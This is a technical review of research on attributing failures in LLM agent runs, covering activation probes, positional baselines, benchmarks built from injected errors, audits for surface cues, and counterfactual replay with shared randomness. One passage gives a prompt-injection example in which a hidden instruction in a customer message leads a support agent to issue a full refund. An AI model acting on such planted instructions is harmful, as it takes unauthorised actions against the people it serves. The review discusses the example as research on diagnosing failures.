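Zheng and colleagues asked whether a judge that answers wrongly lacks the relevant information. They looked for that information in the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these activations and left the model unchanged.

They studied seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model read a failed run once. At every layer, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each step, once after the layer's attention component and once after the rest of the layer. A model with L layers therefore provides 2L places to train a probe. Each probe computes

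s(x) = w · x̂ + b,

where x̂ is the vector of activations after rescaling, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The training examples are individual steps, marked 1 if the annotators had labelled the step as the mistake and 0 otherwise. Because each run has only one labelled step, training gives those steps extra weight. On a new run, the probe scores every step separately and chooses the one with the highest score.

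The next table compares the probes with each model's best result from three prompting methods. It also includes grafting, an intervention described below.

| Model | Algorithm-generated: best prompt | Probe | Grafting | Hand-crafted: best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
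| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 1B | 20.6% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The probes beat the best prompt for every model on both sets. On average, step accuracy rose from 18% to 43% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 8% to 24% on the hand-crafted ones. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and conclude that the models encode much more information about the failing step than appears in their answers.

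Grafting is meant to get this information into the answer. It uses attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of a text influence the current position. The researchers first look for locator heads. They measure how each head distributes its attention over the transcript when the model is about to answer, and treat the step with the most attention as that head's prediction. They keep up to five heads, choosing those whose predictions most often match the labels in the training runs.

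They then find up to five writer heads, which contribute most directly to the step number the model gives as its answer, whether or not that answer is right. On a new run, the locator heads vote on which step was decisive. Grafting then adds a vector of adjustable strength to each writer head's output, making the model more likely to answer with the winning step's number.

On average across the seven models, grafting closed about half the gap between the best prompt and the probe on the algorithm-generated runs, and more than four-fifths on the hand-crafted runs. It needs no label for the run being analyzed, but labels determined which heads could vote. If the push is strong enough, the model will output the step that wins the vote. A higher score therefore shows that the chosen heads attend to the labelled step more often than the model names it, but not that the model had identified that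 step as the cause of the failure.

### Does the probe detect causes or labels?

The probes have an advantage over prompted models because they learn from labelled runs, while a prompted model has to apply a written instruction. Some of the gap could therefore come from the probes learning how the annotators chose their labels. A probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.6% on the algorithm-generated runs, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8 when prompted. Either the small model contains about as much usable information about failures as a much larger one can express in its answers, or the labels follow patterns that are easier to learn than the causes of failure.

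Zheng and colleagues do not report a control that would separate these explanations, such as a classifier that sees only each step's position and the agent's name. If that classifier performed nearly as well as the probes, the activations might be contributing little information beyond the step's position and agent. The researchers also tested probes at every location (56 in Qwen 7B, two for each of its 28 layers) without explaining how they chose the one to report. If 56 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 15%, the best would score about 30% on 28 test runs by luck. Real probes on neighbouring layers are similar, which would reduce the effect, but choosing the location on the test runs could still inflate the results.

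The probe also can't take into account what happens after a step, because these models process text from left to right and the activations at a step depend only on the transcript up to that point. Suppose two coding runs begin with the same wrong diagnosis. In one, the agent carries on and submits a useless repair. In the other, it corrects the mistake but then fails because of a second bug. The probe gives the diagnosis the same score in both runs, although it was decisive only in the first. The probe can still get the second run right if a later step scores higher, but it can't lower the score of a mistake that the agent later corrected. At best, each score measures how much a step resembles the mistakes that annotators tend to label.

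Annotators' labels also depend on how they define the decisive step. Barke and colleagues discuss a Magentic-One run in which an early failure involving the web-browsing agent is labelled in Who&When as the decisive step. They labelled a later step instead, because the orchestrator recovered from the web failure by switching to the file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only after an invented file path. Probes trained on these two sets of labels would learn to favour different steps, even though they would be reading the same activations.

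## Do high benchmark scores show that a judge found the cause?

The simplest pattern a judge or probe could learn from labelled runs is where the labelled step tends to fall. Naagarajan and Streif measured how well position alone predicts the label in their failed customer-service runs, using a rule that always names the last step without reading the run. The rule matched the label in 67% of failures on airline tasks for a Llama agent with 70 billion parameters. For one with 8 billion parameters, it matched 88% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. None of the judges or other methods they tried on these runs did as well.

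Some of the runs are so short that any rule would score well. A random guess is right half the time on the smaller agent's airline failures, partly because 14 of the 34 runs have only one step. On its retail failures, a random guess is right only 31% of the time.

### Why failures by omission put the label at the end

Most of these agents fail by leaving the work undone. In one airline run, the agent thinks, looks up the customer's details, thinks again and hands the customer over to a human without changing the reservation. None of these four steps made the goal impossible to reach, so by convention the researchers label the step where the agent gave up, either the hand-off or its last tool call. Both are at or near the end of the run, so the always-last rule scores well because of this convention.

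The rule loses this advantage on the few failures where replay can confirm the decisive step (66 of 596 in the larger collection). On 38 confirmed cases from a smaller collection, the best positional rule the researchers tested was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that rule is 29% to 61%, which is consistent with a modest positional pattern but not with accuracy close to 96%.

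The convention also gives competent judges low scores. On the larger agent's airline failures with six or more steps, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 runs, apparently because it was looking for an early root cause, and matched the label in only 6. Naagarajan and Streif then told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the label for an omission is the point where the agent gives up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% for the smaller agent and from 5% to 31% for the larger one, but was still lower than the always-last rule's in both cases.

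### Positional lift

To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif subtract what position alone can achieve:

positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule.

One candidate rule always names the first step, another the middle step and a third the last step. Suppose a benchmark has 100 failed runs, with the label on the first step in 5, on the middle step in 10 and on the last step in 40. The best rule finds 40 labels, so a judge that finds 45 has a lift of 5 points. On another benchmark, where the best rule finds only 12 labels in 100 runs, a judge that finds 30 has a lift of 18 points. The second judge has the lower score, but its result is better evidence that it used the content of the runs. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers choose the best rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many splits.

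They also applied a version of the correction to published results on Who&When, including results for four specialized methods. One of these is *AgenTracer*, the small model trained on planted errors and counterfactual replays. In the table, "unclear" means the 95% interval for the lift includes zero.

| Method | Algorithm-generated: accuracy | Lift | Hand-crafted: accuracy | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
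| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | 27.6% | +15.5 |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | +27.0 | 20.7% | +8.6 (unclear) |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 | 17.2% | +5.1 (unclear) |
| CHIEF | – | – | 29.3% | +17.2 |
| Best result in the original study | 25.4% | +9.5 (unclear) | 8.6% | −3.4 (unclear) |

So several methods do better than guessing by position alone, more clearly on the short runs than on the long ones. The margin depends on which position rules are allowed. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, well above the best of the three standard rules. The second-step rule slightly beats the best result in the original study, but RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT beat the rule by 12 to 26 points.

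The second-step rule can also serve as a rough control for position in the probe experiments of Zheng and colleagues, which lacked one. Their probes averaged 43% on the algorithm-generated runs, so a fixed position probably explains some but not all of their success.

A positive lift shows that a method used something other than these positions. The method could still have picked the labelled step because of a telltale phrase in it, without identifying why the run failed.

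### Failures with a planted cause

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then injects an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step and lets the agent continue. The label is the step with the added instruction, so nobody has to judge where the run went wrong.

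Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined whether high scores on such benchmarks require a judge to check a step against the rest of the run. In one household game from Who&When Pro, the agent has to find a book and put it on the sofa. It opens a drawer and finds it empty, then declares the book accounted for and goes to the sofa. To confirm that this is a mistake, a judge has to compare the claim with the earlier steps. A surface cue is a feature that predicts the label without any such comparison. Xu and Gao propose four tests for surface cues:

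- Input restriction gives a simple predictor only part of the run, such as the text of one step, and measures how often it finds the label.
- Cue following moves or rewords the cue, leaves the error in place, and checks whether the judge's answers change.
- Residual accuracy scores the judge only on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong.
- Aggregation recomputes the scores with a different mix of failures or a different metric, and checks whether the ranking of methods survives.

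To restrict the input, they trained a classifier that counts words and scores each step separately. They tested it on the two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays the household game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors when given whole runs.

ALFAgent has a second cue because it records no reasoning after the injected error. Naming the last step with any reasoning is therefore correct in 310 of 311 runs.

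To see whether judges use this second cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible sentences about the task and left the error unchanged. They tested zero-shot judges, which had only received instructions, and two small Qwen models that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels in two separate runs per model.

| Judge | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
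|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 8B, zero-shot | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the zero-shot judges lost at most 9. The single-step classifier, whose input doesn't show where the reasoning stops, also lost 9 points, so the added text itself was only slightly misleading. The fine-tuned judges had mostly learned to depend on where the reasoning ends. At most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, so they were not simply choosing the last such step. Most of the wrong answers were other steps after the error.

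The fine-tuned 8B model still beat GPT-4.1 after the change. That is weak evidence that the model found the cause, because the single-step classifier scored 91% on the same altered runs.

It is less clear what the classifier itself detects. Its accuracy stayed at 98.4% after Xu and Gao deleted recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" and retrained it. The words it weights most heavily include "already", "so" and "now", which often appear when an agent claims progress it has not made. These words could come from the injected instruction or from the mistake itself, and Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests don't separate the two. Either way, a perfect score on these runs doesn't require comparing steps.

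### How the mix of failures changes the ranking

*AgentForesight* (2026) introduced AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both injected errors and natural failures, which agents produced without interference. Its official test set has 108 injected and 55 natural failures. A method reads each run turn by turn and must raise an alarm at the faulty turn. Xu and Gao compared zero-shot judges with two trained classifiers. One uses word counts from the current turn only, and the other is a probe on the activations of Qwen 8B.

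| Method | Natural | Injected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen 8B | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 are very different methods, even though they tie in the last column. Each found 82 of the 163 errors, but they had only 36 in common. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 57%.

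The order of the top two methods also depends on the mix of injected and natural failures. The probe scores 13.9 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on injected failures and 23.6 points lower on natural ones. If w is the share of injected failures, the two methods tie when 13.9w = 23.6(1 − w), which gives w = 0.63. The official share is 0.66, so the probe comes first. With equal numbers of injected and natural failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro would lead by about five points.

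The type of task may explain some of this, because every coding failure in the test is injected. Among the 68 failures on agentic tasks, the probe's advantage on injected errors shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, and the interval includes zero. Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 agentic failures. A classifier that used the words of each turn found 64% of the injected errors, compared with 45% for one that used only structural features such as the turn's position, length and speaker. On natural failures, the words gave no advantage, with the first classifier finding 58% of the errors and the second 63%. Injected errors therefore seem to have recognizable wording, but natural failures also have surface cues, since a classifier that ignores almost all the words can find most of the natural labels.

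A lenient metric can also hide differences between methods. *Aegis* (2025) introduced a benchmark for identifying the faulty agent or agents in a team. One of its metrics, micro-F1, combines precision (the share of blamed agents that were faulty) with recall (the share of faulty agents found). In Xu and Gao's tests, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on this metric, and blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 identified exactly the faulty agents in 20.7% of runs, while blaming every agent did so in 1.5%.

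### Are injected errors worth their traces?

Natural failures also have labelling problems. Wang and colleagues searched the raw Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs ended when a content filter stopped the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A label that must name a responsible agent and step cannot represent such a failure. When researchers inject an error, they at least know what they changed, and they can produce thousands of examples without paying annotators to read every run.

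Researchers who inject an error into a run know what they changed, but not always why the run failed. If an agent would succeed in only 80% of continuations from the chosen step, it would fail in the other 20% without any injection, so some failures attributed to the injected error would come from later mistakes. *Aegis* reduces this risk by starting from deterministic runs that succeed and keeping only the altered runs that fail as intended.

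What a model learns from injected errors can also carry over to natural ones. *Aegis* reports that training on its data improves attribution on Who&When, and AgenTracer has a clear positional lift on Who&When's algorithm-generated runs. The 7-billion-parameter model from *AgentForesight*, trained on AFTraj, reached a step accuracy of 57.7% on Who&When, 19.6 points above GPT-4.1 in the same turn-by-turn test. AFTraj also contains natural failures, which may account for part of that model's skill.

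*ReCast* trains a small network on a language model's activations, and its results suggest how much a score can depend on training and testing with the same kind of failure. When the training and test runs came from the same benchmark, the network scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro and 84.1% on AFTraj, 28 to 30 points above GPT-5.6 Luna, a zero-shot judge that read the runs step by step. When the network was trained on a separate dataset, it scored between 27.0% and 45.4% on Who&When and TraceElephant, 6 to 14 points above the same judge. Learned surface cues would produce such a drop, but so would ordinary differences between the tasks and agents.

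## How can re-running an agent from a middle step test what that step caused?

Replay tests whether a run would have succeeded without a particular mistake. A classifier may find a labelled mistake from its wording, but that does not show whether the mistake changed the outcome. To replay a step, a researcher restores the situation just before it, changes the step or has the agent choose again, lets the agent continue, and compares the new outcome with the original. Replay also works on single sentences of a model's reasoning.

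### Five ways to intervene

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a run as a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from earlier variables and chance. The agent's action depends on the history and chance, the tool's result depends on the action, and the outcome depends on the whole run. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. The table applies the method's five interventions to step 2 of the coding run from the first section, where the agent wrongly blames a helper function.

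| Intervention | What happens at step 2 |
|---|---|
| Resample the action | The agent makes its diagnosis again under the same conditions |
| Replace the action | The researcher inserts the correct diagnosis |
| Replace the observation | The file viewer shows different contents for the helper function |
| Edit the context | The researcher removes a misleading line from the earlier history |
| Change the policy | A different model takes over from this step |

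When an agent is re-run from a middle step, it makes all its later decisions again. Resampling attributes failures to steps without changing the agent or its situation. For each step, the method runs many continuations and reports the change in the failure rate with a confidence interval.

Redrawing a harmless early step can also show an effect, because the agent then makes its later decisions again. The rule from the first section, which the paper calls the point-of-commitment rule, therefore chooses the latest step with a detectable effect.

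### Failures that need two mistakes

Testing one step at a time gives misleading results when a failure requires two mistakes together. *Causal Agent Replay* includes a synthetic example with a known answer. The run fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. The third step has no effect on the outcome. Each of the first two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when it is resampled.

| Steps kept as they were in the failed run | Chance of failure |
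|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Keeping both mistakes instead of neither raises the chance of failure by 0.91, which is the amount to divide between them. The first mistake adds 0.70 if the second is present and 0.21 if it is absent. The same is true of the second mistake with respect to the first. Assigning 0.70 to each gives a total of 1.40, which is more than 0.91, and assigning 0.21 to each gives 0.42, which is less.

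The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be added. Each mistake gets (0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455, and the two shares sum to 0.91. The paper's estimates from sampled runs were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about zero for the third step.

An exact calculation needs the failure rate for every combination of steps, and a run of 60 steps has more than a billion billion combinations. So *Causal Agent Replay* samples random orders of the steps until it reaches a budget. It checked its estimates only against synthetic models, where the right answer was known.

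### When one successful repair is enough

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three corrections. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one of them leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The method found a successful repair for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in arithmetic, programming and web search.

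A single success shows that the run could be rescued from that step, but not that the step caused the failure. As the coding run showed, a few reruns from a harmless step will often include a lucky success. Real agents also recover by chance. When Canale and Soulis replayed an agent's own action at a random step of a failed run, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. In *MASIF* (2026), replay without any correction rescued 42.1% of failed runs on one set of mathematics problems, and correcting the suspected step did not clearly improve on that. Successful runs can also fail by chance when repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

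The corrections in CausalFlow also come from a model that has seen the right answer. The model is told not to use the answer directly, but a correction that hints at it could make a run succeed from almost any step. When the model wasn't shown the answer, the success rate of its proposed corrections fell by 21 percentage points on a set of difficult web-search questions, though it rose by 6 points on the programming tasks.

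Only the programming tasks had a program that could execute the corrected run. For the others, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. Bonagiri and colleagues report a precision of 68% to 84% for the steps they flag. However, they count a flag as correct if any correction of the step leads to success, so flagging a harmless step would count as correct if one correction succeeded by luck.

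### Fresh randomness or the original randomness

Comparing many corrected runs with many uncorrected ones averages out the luck. Another option is to keep the luck the same. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows the difference with a chain of four steps that is simple enough to calculate by hand. Every action is either 0 or 1:

- Step 0 is a coin toss that influences nothing.
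- Step 1, a retrieval of information, is also a coin toss.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that influences nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, acts on the retrieval. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1, copies the retrieval's value if u is below 0.9, and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, so the retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call. In the recorded run, the actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and u was 0.77, so the outcome was 1.

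Mahale defines the effect of a step as the expected outcome after redrawing it, minus the actual outcome. The result depends on what happens to the later steps:

- For the total effect with fresh randomness, the later steps also draw new random numbers.
- For the total effect with the original randomness, the later steps respond to the change but reuse their old random numbers.
- For the direct effect, the later steps repeat their original actions whatever the new action is.
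- The mediated effect is the total effect with the original randomness minus the direct effect. It is the part that works by changing later actions.

| Effect | Step 0 (no influence) | Step 1 (retrieval) | Step 2 (no influence) | Step 3 (tool call) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, fresh randomness | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total, original randomness | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Direct | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
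| Mediated | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval. The retrieval and the tool call are then each 1 only half the time, so the expected outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself has the same effect. Redrawing step 2 gives the tool call another 10% chance of departing from the retrieval, which lowers the expected outcome to 0.95, as does redrawing the tool call itself.

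Mahale proves that these pairs of effects are equal on every run of the chain, so no number of reruns can distinguish the decisive retrieval from a step with no influence.

With the original randomness, redrawing step 0 leaves the retrieval at 1, so the outcome doesn't change. If we redraw the retrieval instead, the tool call copies the new value because u is 0.77. The outcome is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a total effect of −0.5. To find the direct effect, we redraw the retrieval but hold the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 0.5 or 1, with an average of 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25 and the mediated effect is the remaining −0.25.

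### What a zero effect means

If the later steps reuse their original randomness, a step without influence on this chain always gets a zero, but a step with influence can get one too. Suppose u had been 0.95. The tool call would then do the opposite of the retrieval, so exactly one of the two would be 1 and the outcome would be 0.5 whatever the retrieval found. Redrawing the retrieval would have no total effect because the mediated effect would exactly cancel the direct effect, which would be 0.25 in size.

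This happens on about one run in ten. In one of Mahale's simulations, 18 of 300 runs met the condition, and the total effect was zero on all 18. Using fresh randomness doesn't help, because the total effect measured that way is also zero on these runs. The cancellation is exact only when the two paths have equal weight, but a real agent's retrieval could easily have opposing effects. Mahale gives the example of a retrieval that supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag.

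The mediated share of an effect is also misleading when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. In a variant of the chain where the tool call lowers the outcome, the retrieval has a total effect of +0.30, a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40. Its mediated share is therefore 133%, higher than the 100% for a step that works entirely through later actions.

A weakness of the direct effect is that it can depend on behaviour the agent would rarely show. In the recorded run, calculating it means keeping the tool call at 1 even when the new retrieval is 0, although the tool call would be 1 in only 10% of such cases. Mahale recommends reporting how likely that behaviour is.

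A step can also have a measured effect of zero because redrawing it never changes the action. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, every redraw would return the same action, and all its measured effects would be zero even though it contributes half the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differs from the original, since a zero effect is uninformative if the action never changes.

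In the GACA experiment described earlier, the language-model agent chose the same action every time at 47 of the 64 states tested. To learn whether such a step matters, a researcher has to replace the action instead of resampling it.

### The step that decides and the step that executes

*Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The paper argues against blaming the tool call, because the call follows mechanically from the decision. If that is true, redrawing the call does not change the outcome, and the point-of-commitment rule selects the decision.

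On Mahale's chain, however, the same rule selected the tool call in all 60 runs tested. The tool call still departs from the retrieval 10% of the time, so redrawing it has a small effect, and no later step has one. The retrieval had the largest total effect under the original randomness in 52 of the 60 runs.

Mahale considers both answers defensible. The outcome became final at the tool call, but the choice made at the retrieval step accounted for most of the difference. A developer should look at the tool call for a last check before the agent does something harmful, and at the retrieval to prevent the bad decision.

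The point-of-commitment rule can also switch between them for a reason unrelated to the decision. If the tool call copied the retrieval every time instead of 90% of the time, the rule would select the retrieval, even though the retrieval's total effect in the recorded run would still be −0.50.

### Reusing the original randomness in a real agent

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, apply this idea to language-model agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The document collection, the search tool and the grader always respond in the same way, so the only randomness is in how the model chooses its words. A model computes a score ℓ(v) for every possible next token v, where a token is a word or part of a word. One way to sample is to add a random number ξ(v) to each score and choose

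next token = the v with the highest ℓ(v)/τ + ξ(v),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is.

The method assigns each set of random numbers to a turn, a line and a position within the line, so if the researchers replace a search query with a longer one, the model still uses the original random numbers in every later turn. A replacement query that barely affects what follows therefore tends to produce the same continuation and result. With independent reruns, 21.7% of the credits had the wrong sign, meaning that they rewarded a worse-than-average choice or penalized a better-than-average one, compared with 6.9% when the reruns shared random numbers.

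Sharing randomness also means that fewer comparisons are needed to detect small effects. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of comparisons needed with independent reruns, but only doubles it with shared randomness, as long as the alternative action rarely reverses the result in the unexpected direction.

Sharing random numbers works less well once the two histories diverge, because the model's next-token probabilities diverge too. Mahale calculated how often the two runs would choose the same token under a simpler sampling method that uses one random number per token. At a moderate divergence, reusing the random number produced the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending largely on vocabulary size. The best possible way of pairing the runs would do so 82% of the time.

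### Does the restored run match the original?

All these comparisons assume that the restored situation is the same as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools fail at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment or how they restored it. They saved the environment at 24 points and compared the restored runs with the live run.

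| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies differ from one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies differ from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved copies were identical byte for byte, but they left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which tool calls fail. The live run had already used part of that sequence, while every copy started again from the beginning. The copies therefore agreed with one another but were all wrong in the same way. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) makes the related point that, in training, averaging more reruns reduces noise but can't generally remove a systematic shift.

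The script kept retrying until it succeeded, so the final grade was the same in every case. Checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. A language-model agent might change its plan after a failed tool call, but the experiment did not test this.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that replay studies publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unrestored run. Agreement must be exact to support a claim about what would have happened in one particular run with the same randomness, while a claim about success rates only requires restored and original runs to have the same distribution of results. None of the earlier replay methods they examined reported the certificate it needed. Canale and Soulis later came close by using a deterministic environment, re-executing every recorded action and checking each observation byte for byte before intervening.

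The rate of agreement also depends on what researchers compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the verdict. Also resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Much of the gap came from login tokens whose text differed. When the researchers ignored the printed output, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

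Runs can match on all of these checks and still differ. In one of the AppWorld cases, both ways of restoring the run passed, and the database contents were identical. When Liu and Lu then requested a password reset in each, the app gave the same response but stored different data, because the random-number generators were in different states.

### Changing the history that the agent sees

A mistake can affect later steps by changing the environment, for example by damaging a file, but also because the agent goes on reading about it in its own history. To separate the two, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest restoring the environment exactly and changing only the history. They describe four ways to do this:

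- A healed history corrects the agent's earlier errors in the text.
- A provenance swap keeps the text identical but attributes it to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent.
- A placebo history has the same length but harmless or idealized content.
- A counterfactual injection adds an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

In one cited experiment, models explicitly corrected the same wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning. In another, synthetic records of cooperation in a repeated social dilemma raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. Neither experiment had an environment to restore.

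In the coding run, a healed history would replace the wrong diagnosis with the right one after the agent had edited the helper function. The agent would then read a history that doesn't match its files, which might never occur naturally. The experiment would measure the effect of what the agent reads, with the edit already in place. To measure the full effect of the diagnosis, the researcher would have to restart from before the edit.

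### What replay costs and where it is impossible

Saving and restoring the environment takes fairly little time and storage. For coding agents in *RippleCP* (2026), saving took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring took 9.7 seconds, and each save used about 14 megabytes of compressed data. The saves included the files and the agent's visible history, but not the state of running programs.

Re-running the agent usually takes much more computation. Ten continuations from each step of a 60-step run make 600 continuations, each covering half the run on average, so the total is equivalent to about 300 complete runs. With ten continuations per step, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 continuations per step, or about 3,000 complete runs.

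CausalFlow's main experiments were much cheaper and cost about $85 for 555 repairs, including the original runs. But the runs were short, each step had at most three corrections, and on three of the four benchmarks a model's judgement replaced an executable test.

Researchers often can't exactly replay a model that runs on someone else's servers. Mahale cites a measurement in which 1,000 responses to one prompt, generated at temperature zero, included 80 different texts because the model's calculations varied slightly with server load. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, none of four calls reproduced the original response, whereas all 34 calls did on a server they controlled. Researchers using a hosted model can still compare success rates over many continuations, but they usually can't hold the randomness fixed.

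Actions that reach the outside world are harder to replay, because restoring an agent's files doesn't unsend an email or reverse a payment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that agents need additional mechanisms for this, such as transactions or lasting records of completed actions. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids the problem by using simulated tools. External services may also respond differently the second time. In a replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's rate limit blocked a request that had succeeded in the original run.

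Many existing runs can't be replayed because nobody saved enough information. Mahale lists what a log would need, including the order of the steps, their inputs and the random numbers behind each choice. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems from December 2027, but Mahale found no provision that requires logs detailed enough to re-run a single step.

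## Do labelled mistakes match the steps where success was lost?

Replay takes a lot of compute, but it can test whether a mistake marked by a judge or annotator lowered the agent's chance of success, which reading a transcript can't. A researcher restarts the agent from just before and just after the marked step and compares how often it succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label taken from a finished transcript cannot show whether the mistake caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Shen and colleagues measured how often labelled mistakes differ from the steps where success was lost in coding agents.

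### Measuring the chance of success along a run

Their 150 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. The main agent, which used an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, attempted every task eight times and succeeded in 68% of runs. Most tasks were of little use because the agent solved 77 every time and never solved another 28. The researchers therefore took failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times. They selected 64 failures and measured the 47 that they could reproduce exactly.

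They measured the value at a step by replay, giving the agent whatever remained of its 100-step budget. Doing this many times at every step would have cost too much, so they worked in stages:

1. They ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, they tested the midpoint, and kept halving the gap until the drop lay between two consecutive steps.
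3. They raised the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
4. Starting from the first point with no successes, they ran up to 24 continuations per point to find the point of no return.
5. They ran at least 16 continuations just before and just after the steps that judges had labelled.

Each run took about 331 continuations on average. The researchers then fitted a curve that can never rise, so that random fluctuations would not look like extra drops. The decisive interval is the one between two measured points where this curve falls most. In 34 of the 47 runs, it was a single step.

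A point of no return requires 95% confidence that the agent's chance of success is below 15% from there on. If all 24 continuations from a step fail, the upper limit on that chance is 10%, which meets the requirement. A single success raises the limit to 19%, which doesn't. All 47 runs had such a point, but success after it is only unlikely and still possible. In two of the runs, for example, the point came before the first step, although the agent had solved both tasks in two of its eight attempts.

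The decisive step is harder to locate. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the fitted curves, it recovered the correct step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Even a judge that always named the true step would therefore often disagree with the measured step.

### Where the judges' labels fell

The main judges were four OpenAI models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. Their instructions came from Traverse, a benchmark. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. Each judge had to name the earliest thought or action that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and that contributed to the failure, or answer that there was no mistake. The four judges gave 188 answers on the 47 failed runs.

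| Where the label fell | Answers |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive interval | 67 |
| Inside it | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
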